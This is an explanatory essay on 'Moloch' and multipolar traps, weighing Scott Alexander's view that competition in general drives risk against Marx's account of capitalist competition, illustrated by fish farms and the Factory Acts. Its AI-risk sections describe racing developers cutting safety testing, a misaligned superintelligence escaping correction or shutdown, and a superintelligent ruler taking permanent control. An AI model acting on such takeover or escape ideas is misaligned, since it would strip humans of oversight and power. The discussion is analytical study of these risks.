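# Moloch and multipolar traps: is capitalism or competition the cause of AI risk?

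## What a multipolar trap is and what the dispute is about

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each do what is best for themselves, and all end up with a result they like less than one they could have reached together. "Multipolar" means that there are several independent powers and none can dictate to the rest. A trap can form even when nobody is stupid or wicked and everybody sees the bad result coming. In an arms race between two countries, for example, both would rather spend the money on something else, but neither dares to stop alone.

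The American blogger Scott Alexander popularized the nickname Moloch for the trap in 2014. He used it as a figure of speech for competition that makes every competitor sacrifice something they all value. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the name because they think AI companies and governments are in such a trap, and are giving up safety to stay ahead. Critics of capitalism since Marx have described firms in much the same terms. Whether the two groups are making the same complaint matters for policy. If private ownership and profit drive reckless AI development, taking the laboratories into public ownership should help, but if any race has that effect, a public laboratory in a race will be just as reckless.

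### Where the name comes from

In the Book of Leviticus, God forbids the Israelites to offer their children to Moloch. Readers traditionally took Moloch for a Canaanite god, though since 1935 some scholars have argued that the word meant a type of sacrifice. In modern languages the name came to stand for anything that demands a terrible sacrifice. Jairus Banaji, in Historical Materialism's *Allen Ginsberg*, quotes an 1862 manuscript in which Marx likened interest-bearing capital to a Moloch that claims the whole world as its due. In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), Moloch is a monstrous machine at the center of an automated factory.

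According to his own notes, the American poet Allen Ginsberg took the name Moloch from Lang's film for "Howl", which he wrote in 1954 and 1955. Part I of the poem is a catalogue of people broken by madness, drugs and poverty. Part II opens by asking what did this to them and answers "Moloch", a word that appears 39 times in that part, according to Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*. Many readers took Moloch to mean capitalism. EBSCO's reference article *Howl by Allen Ginsberg* describes Moloch as a symbol of the physical and psychological effects of American capitalism, and a Queen Mary University of London teaching page with the same title gives a similar reading.

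Ginsberg's poem gives good grounds for reading Moloch as capitalism, with its banks, its factories and its "Moloch whose blood is running money". But it also includes prisons, armies, "stunned governments" and the hydrogen bomb. Banaji keeps the capitalist reading by counting the military state as part of capitalism "in the more total sense". Ginsberg himself gave a different account when he answered questions at a college in 1995, saying that Moloch starts as something external, which he identified with "hyper-technology, hyper-industrialization", and ends up within the mind (*Georgian Court Q & A*, published by the Allen Ginsberg Project in 2024). Alexander built his essay "Meditations on Moloch" on the poem, and granted that capitalism was a big piece of the picture but argued that competition in general fitted better. The poem can't really settle this, because the interpretation depends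 on whether the reader counts armies as part of capitalism.

### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's best-known example of the trap is older than the essay. It is in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017. He first wrote the text in 2010, according to *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a reply on the blog Nintil. He aimed it at libertarians who think that free trade always serves everyone best.

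In one thought experiment, a lake has a thousand identical fish farms, each with a different owner and each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste pollutes the water, which costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. Together, the thousand farms' waste costs each farm $1,000 a month, so nobody earns anything. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If all thousand owners run one, each earns $700 a month.

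Now one owner, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300, and his pollution lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so he earns $999 while everybody else earns $699. In general, if *k* farms run no filter, a farm without a filter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit of a farm with a filter | Monthly profit of a farm without one | Monthly profit of the whole lake |
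|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Each owner earns more by switching off their filter, whatever the other owners do. Switching off saves $300 and does $1 of damage to the owner's own fish, a gain of $299. The other 999 owners also lose $1 each, but the owner who switches off doesn't bear that $999 loss. So owners switch off their filters one after another. Once more than 300 are off, even the owners who switched off earn less than the $700 they would all have had with every filter running. Steve may well regret switching off by then, but he would lose another $299 by switching his own filter back on.

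The lower rows of the table matter for the argument about capitalism. Once 700 filters are off, an owner who still runs one earns nothing, and if more go off, that owner loses money every month. An owner who cares more about clean water than profit can hold out for a while but eventually goes bankrupt. Owners who were at first only tempted to stop filtering therefore end up having to, if the farm is their only living.

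When competitors match each other's cuts step by step like this, the trap is called a race to the bottom. The same can happen with wages, taxes or safety standards instead of filters.

Steve's first remedy is a voluntary pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 to the signatories' $699, and the signatories begin to drop out. Steve solves the problem by declaring himself King of the Lake and threatening force against anyone without a filter. On these figures, any penalty above $299 a month is enough, because an owner who switches off the filter is then worse off however many others do the same. Coordination here means an agreement and a way to enforce it, and the pact had only the agreement. Alexander adds that dividing the lake into private plots would not help, since waste drifts across the boundaries. His real-world parallel is the northern cod fishery off Canada. He argues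 that fishermen in such a fishery hear the warnings, but none of them wants to fish less when competitors would catch more to make up the difference.

One objection is that real people are not this selfish. Nintil, in a separate reply to Alexander's Moloch essay, suggests that one or two small changes, such as making people 95% selfish instead of 100%, would let niceness win. In this lake, that change would not be enough. Suppose an owner counts every dollar a neighbour loses as a loss of five cents. The harm to the neighbours from switching off the filter then counts as about $50 to the owner, who gains $299 and so still switches it off. The owner would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents to keep it on. Where the private gain is smaller relative to the harm to others, a little kindness could be enough, so the objection does count against the idea that traps are everywhere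 and inescapable.

We can't tell from the lake example whether capitalism is to blame. The farms are private firms seeking profit, which fits the case against capitalism. But the arithmetic would be the same if the farms were a thousand villages counting baskets of fish instead of profits. The King's rule also ends the trap while leaving every farm private and profitable.

### Rivalry, capitalism and market dependence

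Rivalry is any competition between firms, states, offices or people, whether or not it is for profit. It is much older than capitalism. The Greek historian Thucydides described how the growth of Athens alarmed Sparta and led to war in the fifth century BC, and neither city had anything like a modern capitalist economy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that analysts ever since have seen such shifts of power as a cause of war.

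Capitalism is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Capitalism* (2026) describes it as perhaps the most contested concept there is, though many people would accept a list of features that includes private ownership of productive assets, wage labour, markets that steer resources, and production for profit. In short, capitalism is an economy in which most productive property is private, most people work for wages, and firms must make a profit to survive. Each of these features is far older than capitalism, so the combination is what distinguishes it.

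Some theorists define capitalism more broadly. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, for example, uses the word for a whole social order that depends on nature, political institutions and unpaid care in the home as well as on the market. There is a case for this, but the narrower, economic definition allows evidence to count against the claim that capitalism is to blame. A definition wide enough to include every army would make every arms race capitalist automatically.

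Even on the narrow definition, a market is not the same as capitalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, market socialists think socialism could in principle keep wage labour, profit-seeking firms and extensive markets, as long as private owners do not hold the means of production. Other socialists reply that such a system would be almost indistinguishable from capitalism.

People can also seek profit without much rivalry. The Marxist historian Ellen Meiksins Wood, in *The Agrarian Origins of Capitalism*, describes the merchants who ran most of the world's trade as late as the seventeenth century. They profited by buying goods at a low price in one market and selling them at a higher price in another. No single market forced them to produce more cheaply than a competitor or go out of business.

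Wood says they lacked market dependence, which is the condition of people or firms that must sell successfully on a market to get what they need to survive. Her example is the tenant farmer in sixteenth-century England. Most French peasants still held their own land and could feed themselves from it whatever happened to prices. But a growing number of English tenants paid rents that moved with the market and had to outbid others for their leases. A tenant with higher costs than the neighbours could lose the land. In Wood's account, this dependence turned competition, accumulation and the search for ever higher productivity from options into necessities.

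That gives critics of capitalism a more exact claim than "greed causes races". An owner on the lake who keeps filtering at a loss will be ruined unless they have something else to live on, such as a vegetable garden. On this view, capitalism matters because it takes away those other means of support. States face a similar problem. Sparta, for example, could not simply opt out of Greek politics.

### AI risk, and why a race might raise it

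AI risk here means the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, above all by escaping human control or by leaving people without power over their own future. The worry is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Rendall and colleagues distinguish artificial general intelligence, which would do most mental work at least as well as the most competent humans, from superintelligence, which would far exceed that. If such a system were misaligned, meaning that it had goals its makers did not intend, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. Experts differ widely on how likely this is. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues describes some experts who think loss of control is implausible and others who think it is likely enough to matter.

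A race to build AI could raise the risk through the same incentive that leads Steve to pollute the lake. Testing an AI system takes time, staff and computing power. A developer who fears that a rival is close has a reason to test less and release sooner, because the developer keeps the whole advantage but shares the danger with everybody else. Rendall and colleagues fear this kind of race to the bottom between the United States and China, in addition to two older dangers of arms races, losing to the rival and stumbling into war. Steve gains nothing extra by being first, but some writers expect the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the world. That prospect would tempt developers to skip tests much more strongly than $299 tempts Steve to pollute.

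Competition does not have to lower standards. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A company that sells software to hospitals may win customers by being more careful than its competitors, in which case competition raises standards.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may change their answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied for the most severe risk, at 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example,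 more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of human extinction.

These ratings are considered opinions, not measured frequencies. The experts read a description of a race that increases the risk of unsafe releases and then judged how bad that would be, so the wording assumed part of the answer. The description also grouped developers with "state-like actors" and combined their motives as "strategic or economic advantage", so an expert who blames shareholders and one who blames generals could give the same rating.

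People who accept that a race is dangerous can still hold one of three views about its cause, and each leads one to expect different things:

- Capitalism is the root of AI risk. Firms race because they must make a profit to survive, and governments race largely on their behalf. Laboratories and states outside the profit system should then be much more willing to go slowly.
- Rivalry is the root, and capitalism is one case of it. States, public laboratories and ambitious individuals should then take similar risks whenever losing would cost them enough, with or without a profit to be made.
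- Capitalism is a distinct cause that makes rivalry much worse. Dangerous races should then turn up under any economic system, but they should be faster and harder to stop where the competitors depend on the market for their survival.

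## Alexander's argument that competition itself is the problem

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) asks who keeps a bad system going when everybody in it hates it. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. If the citizens all expect one another to obey, each will take the shocks and help kill anyone who refuses, because otherwise the others would kill them. The rules could last for centuries with no dictator and no supporters.

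Alexander concedes that this example is contrived. He then gives fourteen cases that he says come from the real world, though some are hypothetical, including the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, and an island of rats who compose works of art.

### The rule and the fourteen examples

The first rats on the island have plenty of food and plenty of time for art. They breed until there are ten thousand of them and the food runs short. One sect then gives up art to spend more time foraging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation than of the other rats, and eventually no rat makes art. Any sect that revives it dies out, as does any sect that limits itself to two children per couple to relieve the crowding. Alexander calls this a Malthusian trap, after the English writer Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population outgrows its food supply until misery stops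 the growth.

Alexander draws a general rule from such cases. In a competition for X, which could be food, sales, votes or military strength, a chance eventually comes up to get more X by giving up something else of value. The competitors who take it prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. The process repeats until there is nothing left to trade away.

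The rule covers two processes. In the first, competitors knowingly make the sacrifice, as the fish-farm owners do when they switch off their filters. The second is selection, in which those who keep the old value leave fewer descendants or go out of business. Because selection doesn't require anyone to decide anything, Alexander can apply the rule even to creatures that don't know what is happening to them.

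Alexander's fifth example is capitalism. An owner in a cutthroat clothing industry runs a sweatshop at minimal profit and would like to pay the workers more. But higher wages would force the owner to raise prices, customers would switch to cheaper rivals, and the business would fail. The rivals may be equally nice people, but none dares to raise wages without a firm guarantee that the others won't undercut them.

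Alexander did not sort the fourteen by economic system, but it is easy to do.

| No. | Example | Who competes | What they give up | Part played by capitalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Two prisoners | The result both would prefer | None |
| 2 | Dollar auction | Bidders for a $1 note, where the runner-up also pays | As much as $10 | None |
| 3 | Fish farms | Farm owners | Clean water | Private firms compete |
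| 4 | Malthusian trap | Rats | Art and leisure | None |
| 5 | Capitalism | Clothing firms | Decent wages | Private firms compete |
| 6 | Two-income trap | Families who want houses near good schools | Time at home, financial security | Private housing market |
| 7 | Agriculture | Early peoples | The perhaps happier life of hunter-gatherers | None |
| 8 | Arms races | States | Money for health, education and infrastructure | None |
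| 9 | Cancer | Cells | The health of the body | None |
| 10 | Race to the bottom | Governments | Taxes and regulation | Private firms are the prize |
| 11 | Education | Students who want prestigious degrees | Time and money | Private employers reward the degree |
| 12 | Science | Scientists and journals | Reliable methods | None |
| 13 | Corporate welfare | Officials | Public money | Private firms give donations |
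| 14 | Congress | Representatives | The good of the whole country | None |

Private firms are the competitors in only two of Alexander's fourteen examples. In four more, capitalism supplies the setting or the prize. The other eight could happen in a country without capitalists, and two of those, the rats and the cancer cells, involve no humans. The range of examples shows how widely he means the rule to apply, but not how common each kind of trap is, because he chose them.

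He divides the list after the tenth example. In the first ten, competition is so fierce that anyone who refuses the sacrifice fails. In the last four, something else, usually social stigma, restrains the competitors, so conditions stay tolerable but obvious waste continues. For example, no scientist gains by switching alone to stricter statistics, which produce fewer striking results.

Some of the fourteen examples fit the rule badly. Nintil objects that bidders in a dollar auction have no second value to sacrifice, and that a cancer cell makes no decisions and dies with the body. Corporate welfare may not be a trap, since the firms that receive the money want it to continue. The same objection applies to many real disputes in which one side benefits from the arrangement and would fight to keep it.

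### Four brakes

If the rule always held, everyone would already be living at subsistence level. Alexander gives what he calls three bad reasons why we aren't, and one good reason, coordination.

Spare resources are the simplest limit on competition. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat, and for a while they don't need to fight over it. Alexander thinks humanity now has a similar surplus, and he borrows the economist Robin Hanson's name for the present, the "dream time". While the surplus lasts, people can put effort into art or philosophy without losing out to those who don't.

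Physical limits also restrain competition. A slave owner who saved money by withholding food and sleep would soon get less work from his slaves, so competition can push cruelty only so far. Alexander follows the historian John Moes, who argued that slavery in the American South was probably inefficient and that ancient owners often did better by paying slaves or letting them buy their freedom. This is one of his weaker examples. Nintil replies that the economic historian Robert Fogel, and most of the later literature, found Southern slavery efficient. If they are right, physical limits still leave room for a great deal of cruelty.

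The third brake is that some contests reward pleasing people. Firms win partly by satisfying customers, and politicians by satisfying voters. Alexander imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans and competes with other plantations to survive. The Americans will stop buying if quality drops too far, and the workers will leave if wages do. Competition therefore protects customers and workers as long as the plantation needs them.

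He then describes several ways the connection can fail. The plantation finds a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers ill, and neither the customers nor the regulators know. A baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job, so wages can fall. Someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply than a person, and the plantation fires all its workers. A rare bird living on the land never had any protection, because no customer or worker cares enough about it to stop buying or quit. He thinks elections have the same weakness. Shorter prison terms might be good policy, but a politician who supports them risks being blamed for any crime a released prisoner commits.

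Coordination is different because people do it on purpose. Governments use laws and police, but schools also punish cheats and students shun them. Alexander counts guilds, religions, friendships and even criminal organisations as ways of making people keep to an agreement. But all these groups are made up of people who compete for jobs and status, so they can fall into traps of their own.

### How technology could wear the brakes out

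New technology gives competitors new opportunities to trade something away. Nobody could give up clean air for steam power before the steam engine was invented, and no country had to match its rivals' nuclear weapons before they existed. Alexander considers each brake on competition and argues that enough technology overcomes it.

Alexander argues that technology would weaken the physical limits on cruelty. Drugs could keep a slave awake and calm, satellite tracking could stop escapes, and a robot that needs no sleep would remove those limits altogether. Spare resources would also disappear. Human numbers grow slowly, since a pregnancy takes nine months and a child needs about eighteen years of care, but a mind that ran on a computer could copy itself very quickly. Unless everybody agreed to ban such copying, the copies would multiply until they had used up all the hardware and were living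 at subsistence.

Alexander argues that markets would stop rewarding firms for pleasing people once machines did every job better and more cheaply. People would then have nothing to offer as workers, and without wages they would be no use as customers either, though he allows that a few owners of robots might do well. Other writers have since developed this worry under the name "gradual disempowerment". Democracy would also suffer, because research into persuasion makes propaganda more effective whether or not it is true.

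That leaves coordination, which the Internet makes easier. But Alexander worries about technologies that put some activities beyond anyone's control, such as the untraceable sale of dangerous goods. He also says that coordination works only if the people coordinating have most of the force on their side, and a superintelligence would have most of the force instead.

The argument about markets is the most solid part, because it assumes only that machines replace workers and that markets serve those who can pay. The argument about copying requires much more exotic technology. Both also assume that coordination has already failed. A working government could limit the copying or share out the robots' earnings, and Nintil sees no reason why laws and rights should restrain living people but not emulated ones. So the first three brakes could fail without disaster if coordination, the fourth, held,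 and Alexander's pessimism depends mostly on coordination failing too.

### Two endings and a gardener

Alexander sees two ways this could end. In one, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, people build a superintelligence but fail to give it the right goal, and it converts everything it can reach into something pointless, such as paper clips. In the other, which he takes from Hanson, emulated human minds compete as workers and edit themselves to work harder. They give up art, love and philosophy, and may eventually give up consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared such a world to a Disneyland without children, because it would be full of technical marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

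Only the second ending is a multipolar trap. A superintelligence that makes paper clips has no rivals, and nobody forces it to sacrifice anything. Both endings involve a misaligned optimiser, a process or system that pushes steadily towards a goal people don't want. Alexander uses "Moloch" for both, so he doesn't separate his case against competition from a case against powerful optimisation of any kind. He also says very little about AI companies racing one another. He comes closest when he imagines a country that bans research on strong AI while its neighbours carry on.

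If a trap needs several competitors, a single power above them all can end it. Alexander sees some merit in the case for monarchy for this reason. A king whose power is permanently secure has no one to compete with, so he has no competitive incentive to sacrifice what he values. But everyone else then depends on the whims of one person. Alexander presents this as a trade-off in which central control risks a Stalin and its absence risks every multipolar trap.

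Writers in neoreaction, a movement that favours monarchy and strict hierarchy, wanted to go further and build a society protected from the worst kinds of competition. Alexander considers this the strongest argument for authoritarianism, but he doesn't support the movement and had written *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) to rebut its beliefs. He argues that the protection would fail because a country that controls its markets and bans dangerous research still has to face foreign armies and competitors. It can join their race, lose to them, or spend more and more of its wealth on protecting itself.

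Alexander concludes that the ruler must control everything. The first superintelligence might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind, and it could then suppress all competition permanently. If it shared human values, it could protect them for good. Alexander calls this ruler a Gardener and thinks installing one is the only way to keep competition from eroding human values. His remedy and the paper-clip scenario both depend on this sudden leap in power and differ only in the machine's values.

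### How fierce is real competition?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019) that the world does not look the way Alexander's rule predicts. He goes through the fourteen examples and argues that repeated prisoner's dilemmas often end in cooperation, people in Malthusian conditions usually still have a life outside work, employers often pay more than the minimum wage, most military budgets stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and coffee is not regularly poisoned. He concedes only the example of Congress, and he admits that his answer on education, that somebody occasionally learns something, is a bit of a cop-out.

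In a follow-up, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz explains what he thinks Alexander got wrong. Economists call competition perfect when many sellers offer identical goods to buyers who know everything, firms enter and leave freely, and transport costs nothing. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit, and no seller has money left over for better wages or cleaner water. Mowshowitz agrees that such competition would destroy every value except the one being competed over. Because many values have survived, he infers that real competition is nearly always imperfect. He regards even a farmers' market, a common example of near-perfect competition, as highly imperfect.

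He also doubts that extreme competition can last. A society that uses all its reserves to win today has nothing left for raising children, maintaining infrastructure or defending its norms, and eventually a new threat causes it to collapse. But he thinks some markets are worse than perfect competition. In ride-hailing, and at times among airlines, too many firms paid to enter, hoping for large profits later, and then could neither make money nor easily leave.

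In a later essay, *Studies On Slack*, Alexander argues for a middle course. He imagines eyeless animals that could evolve an eye only by acquiring three parts in order. Each part requires extra food and is useless without the other two. If competition is total, an animal with one part starves before its descendants can acquire the rest. A species therefore improves fastest somewhere between total competition and none.

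The survival of so many good things, though, is a weaker reply to *Meditations on Moloch* than Mowshowitz suggests. Alexander agreed that they had survived and gave four reasons, but the two disagree about whether those reasons are temporary. Mowshowitz thinks good things have survived too consistently for it to be luck, which is a fair point about the past. But he concedes that holding out won't work against artificial general intelligence or any other very strong optimiser. His argument is a good reason not to despair about present-day society, but it is much less reassuring about advanced AI.

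Nintil argues that people are not wholly selfish, based partly on how they behave in real dilemmas. Players of the prisoner's dilemma often cooperate, even when they are real prisoners, and most dealings are repeated, so cheating today hurts the cheater later. In the country of electric shocks, a family could agree over dinner that the rules were absurd and trust one another not to carry out the killing, and the idea could spread. Companies also make peace; by Peter Thiel's account, many people at PayPal worked 100-hour weeks to defeat Elon Musk's X.com, until both sides began to fear a financial crash and merged on equal terms in 2000.

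The merger is an odd counterexample, because it worked by removing the competition. The owners wanted profit both before and after it, and the race stopped when only one company was left, as Alexander would expect. Kindness alone faces a harder problem because competition selects against it, and one generous owner in a cutthroat industry will still go out of business. Kindness works best among people who know each other and expect to meet again.

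Nintil questions Alexander's assumption that the sweatshop owner would gladly pay more if his rivals did the same. Perhaps the owner doesn't care about the workers, in which case he prefers low wages and no pact among owners would raise them. We can't tell from the example which is true, because a kind owner and a callous one pay the same wage while competition is intense. We would have to see whether owners pay more when competition eases and they can afford to.

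Alexander's rat example relies on Malthusian reasoning, and Bret Devereaux, a historian of ancient Rome, explains the limits of that reasoning in *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*. He was answering readers who insist that no ancient society could stay better off than another for long, and does not discuss Alexander. Malthus's logic is sound, he says, if population grows exponentially, resources grow only linearly, and the process has unlimited time. But farming is perhaps 20,000 years old, and farming populations grew slowly, so a new technique, an invasion or a plague often arrived before they reached the limit of their resources. Even at that limit, a family with a tiled roof and water from an aqueduct lives better than a family in a thatched hut that eats the same amount. In modern times, birth rates have fallen as societies grew richer. World population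 looks set to peak at around 10.5 billion later this century, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many.

One commenter on Devereaux's post suggests as a compromise that Malthusian pressure is real but usually counteracted by disease, technology, trade and migration. Alexander could accept that, since he too says that real evolution falls short of the pure case. His fear is about minds that can copy themselves, and the argument from time supports that fear because such minds could multiply much faster than people. A farming population that grows by 0.1% a year takes about 700 years to double. If a program and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, there would be more than a billion copies after 30 days, provided they could find enough computers.

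### Does the way out need a ruler?

Even if traps are as bad as Alexander thinks, people may be able to escape them without a Gardener. Another of Devereaux's commenters cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for showing that informal, traditional ways of sharing a resource surprisingly often did better than either privatisation or state ownership. In one of her cases, the Swiss Alpine village of Törbel, the villagers solved much the same problem as the fish farmers without a King of the Lake. A rule from 1517 forbade them to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, and the official who enforced it kept half of each fine.

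Alexander's argument allows for this, since he lists traditions and gentlemen's agreements among the ways to coordinate. Ostrom's work casts doubt on his claim that a single ruler is the "only way", though Törbel was an easy case in some respects. The villagers knew one another, anyone could count the cows, and grazing an extra cow could not give anyone control of the valley. An agreement is harder to keep when rivals can hide what they are doing and a single success might decide the competition.

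Several readers of the essay have disputed the idea that a monarch stands outside competition. A king has to satisfy the generals, officials and courtiers who could replace him, and Stalin needed the army and the party elite. On this view, a dictator competes just as an elected leader does, but has fewer people to please. Nintil adds that kings compete with one another, so a monarch who wants to attract capital may have to match a neighbour's low taxes.

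These objections apply to any human ruler, but not to the superintelligence Alexander finally asks for, which would need no generals and have no neighbours. His remedy works only if the ruler is absolute, and if an absolute ruler had the wrong values, nobody could correct the mistake.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) takes up this danger in *When "yang" goes wrong*. He uses the Chinese word yang for the urge to control things rather than let them be. As he reads the essay, Alexander starts by calling the choice between control and freedom a hard trade-off and ends by choosing control, despite a substantial risk of getting a Stalin. Carlsmith is also uneasy about how much this ambition resembles that of the AI people fear. A paper-clip-making AI would impose its own goal on the universe, and people who want a Gardener with human values are, in a way, seeking to do the same with theirs.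 Political traditions value checks and balances and individual rights partly because of past experience with people who sought great power.

Carlsmith treats the argument's premise as an open empirical question too. He thinks it isn't clear how badly goodness does in competition, even in the long run, or how well systems smarter than humans would coordinate with one another. Yudkowsky, for example, seems to expect that sufficiently rational agents would avoid multipolar traps. Carlsmith also doesn't oppose all strong control. He wants it to be illegal to make bioweapons in a basement, and would apply the same logic to AI if it carries over. Many levels of control lie between a ban of that kind and a ruler of the universe.

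Alexander would answer that anything less than complete control leaves a rival who can restart the race. That is a prediction about how often partial agreements break down. He supports it with vivid examples of failure but does not count the agreements that have lasted.

### Capitalism as one instance

*Meditations on Moloch* treats capitalism as one instance of the problem, not its root. Alexander argues that capitalism is only a big piece of Ginsberg's Moloch, because some of the poem's lines, such as one about a cloud of hydrogen, make little sense as descriptions of capitalism. He later discusses a list of four destructive forces by the neoreactionary writer Warg Franklin: capitalism, war, evolution and memetics (the spread of ideas). War and evolution are far older than capitalism, and Alexander says that all four are the same processes he has been describing.

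He also credits capitalism as one of the brakes. He thinks that making firms compete to satisfy customers, and politicians compete to satisfy citizens, was one of civilisation's greatest advances and the reason capitalist democracies have done so much better than other systems. This praise and his remedies both suggest that he does not see capitalism as the root of the problem. He wants governments to regulate firms and a Gardener to rule over everyone, but does not propose to abolish private ownership.

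In Alexander's example of capitalism, an industry with cutthroat price competition, the competition causes all the harm. But someone could accept all fourteen of his examples and still believe that private ownership and dependence on the market make competition harsher, because he doesn't address that question.

Alexander agrees with capitalism's critics on one point. He says that some employers are greedy, but others face such intense competition that anyone who behaved better would lose the business to someone who didn't. He admits he knows very little about Marx, but thinks Marx understood this very well, and that people who summarize him as saying "capitalists are greedy" do him a disservice.

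## Marx's argument that competition enforces the demands of capital

Alexander's praise of Marx is deserved. In *The Working Day*, the tenth chapter of the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx describes employers who kept children at work through the night. He argues that competition imposes the requirements of capitalist production on every owner from outside, as "external coercive laws", so overwork does not, on the whole, depend on the "good or ill will" of the individual owner.

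Marx's argument starts from the difference between what a day's work costs the employer and what it produces. Suppose a spinner needs six hours to produce goods worth a day's wage. In a twelve-hour day, the other six hours are what Marx calls surplus labour, and their product belongs to the mill-owner. If the owner extends the day to fourteen hours for the same wage, surplus labour rises by a third, and the owner can cut prices and still make a good profit. Competing mill-owners then have to lengthen their own working day or lose customers. Marx builds this on the theory that labour is the source of value, which few economists now accept. But the argument about competition doesn't depend on that theory, because longer hours at the same daily wage lower a firm's costs either way.

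Factory owners benefited from even a few extra minutes of work. Government factory inspectors calculated that an owner who started the day a little early, ended it a little late and shortened each meal break gained 5 hours and 40 minutes of work a week, or about 27 working days a year.

Marx writes that the employer, in his role as employer, is "only capital personified", and he compares capital to a vampire, a figure of speech like Alexander's Moloch. He means that anyone who owns a mill and wants to keep it will end up behaving in much the same way. His own sources suggest that the owner's character mattered somewhat more than this implies. During the slump of 1857–58, the inspector Leonard Horner found illegal overwork even though many mills in his district had closed or stood idle, and he blamed "unscrupulous men" who wanted the extra profit. Other owners obeyed the law and complained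 about those who didn't.

### The potters who asked for a law

The best evidence for Marx's claim is in a note to the same chapter of *Capital Volume One*. According to the note, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned early in 1863 for "some legislative enactment" to limit child labour. The owners said that they deplored the evils of the trade but that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement". They recognised that they had the fish farmers' problem, much as some AI companies now say they need governments to set rules for everyone.

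The same note describes a pact that did take effect. When cotton became expensive, the mill-owners of Blackburn agreed to shorten working hours for a fixed period, which ended in November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, used the lower output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

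Employers can also want a law for selfish reasons, as the Blackburn firms did when they sought protection from bigger competitors. The 26 potteries were large, and a limit on child labour might have hurt smaller rivals more than it hurt them, so their petition doesn't prove good intentions. But it is good evidence that they didn't expect a voluntary agreement to hold.

### What the Factory Acts changed

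By 1863 Parliament had been legislating on factory work for sixty years. This is how Marx tells the story.

| Acts | What they required | How owners got round them |
|---|---|---|
| Five Acts, 1802–1833 | Limits on factory labour | They ignored them, since Parliament had paid for no officials to enforce them |
| 1833 | In textile mills, 8 hours a day for most children aged 9 to 13 and 12 hours for those aged 13 to 18, with no night work | They moved children about in relays too complicated for inspectors to follow |
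| 1844 | A 12-hour limit for women, usually 6½ hours for children under 13, and a public clock to measure the day | They started children of eight in the afternoon and kept them until 8.30 p.m. |
| 1847 | 10 hours for women and under-18s from May 1848 | They brought back the relays, and won a court case over them in 1850 |
| 1850 and 1853 | 10½ hours on weekdays and 7½ on Saturdays, with the same start, finish and mealtimes for all | The fixed times put an end to the relays |

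The law alone did very little, because in many districts the magistrates who judged the cases were mill-owners themselves. In Stockport, the inspector refused to approve a relay scheme proposed by a cotton-spinner named Eskrigge. Eskrigge later sat on the bench that acquitted another spinner of using the same scheme, and then introduced it in his own mill. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, won the support of the magistrates in only one, and gave up.

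Weak enforcement also made competition harder for firms that obeyed the law. Owners who had complied with the 1833 Act petitioned Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it. By 1850 some owners were complaining that manufacturers in large towns could evade the law, while those in the country couldn't find enough workers to run relays. That year's compromise gave them all the same hours.

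Marx says that the regulated industries developed wonderfully between 1853 and 1860, and that their owners proudly contrasted them with trades that were still unregulated. After a commission on child employment reported in 1863, Parliament extended the law to all earthenware manufacture, as the potters had asked.

So far this supports Alexander. The state acted as King of the Lake, the race to the bottom on hours ended in the trades the Acts covered, and the mills stayed private and profitable. But Marx denies that the owners as a group wanted to escape that race. He attributes the Acts to half a century of struggle by the workers, who found allies among Tory landowners angry with the manufacturers over free trade. Most owners fought the limits. As the ten-hour day approached, they also cut wages where they could, by at least 25% in all.

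In the steel firms' evidence to the commission, John Brown & Co. objected to a ban on night work for boys under 18 and gave the extra expense as the only reason. Sanderson Brothers thought the cost would be too small to let manufacturers raise the price of steel, and so would come out of their profits. A British law would have bound their British competitors too, so fear of being undercut at home doesn't explain this opposition. Foreign competition may have been part of it, but these owners also wanted the profit from cheap labour.

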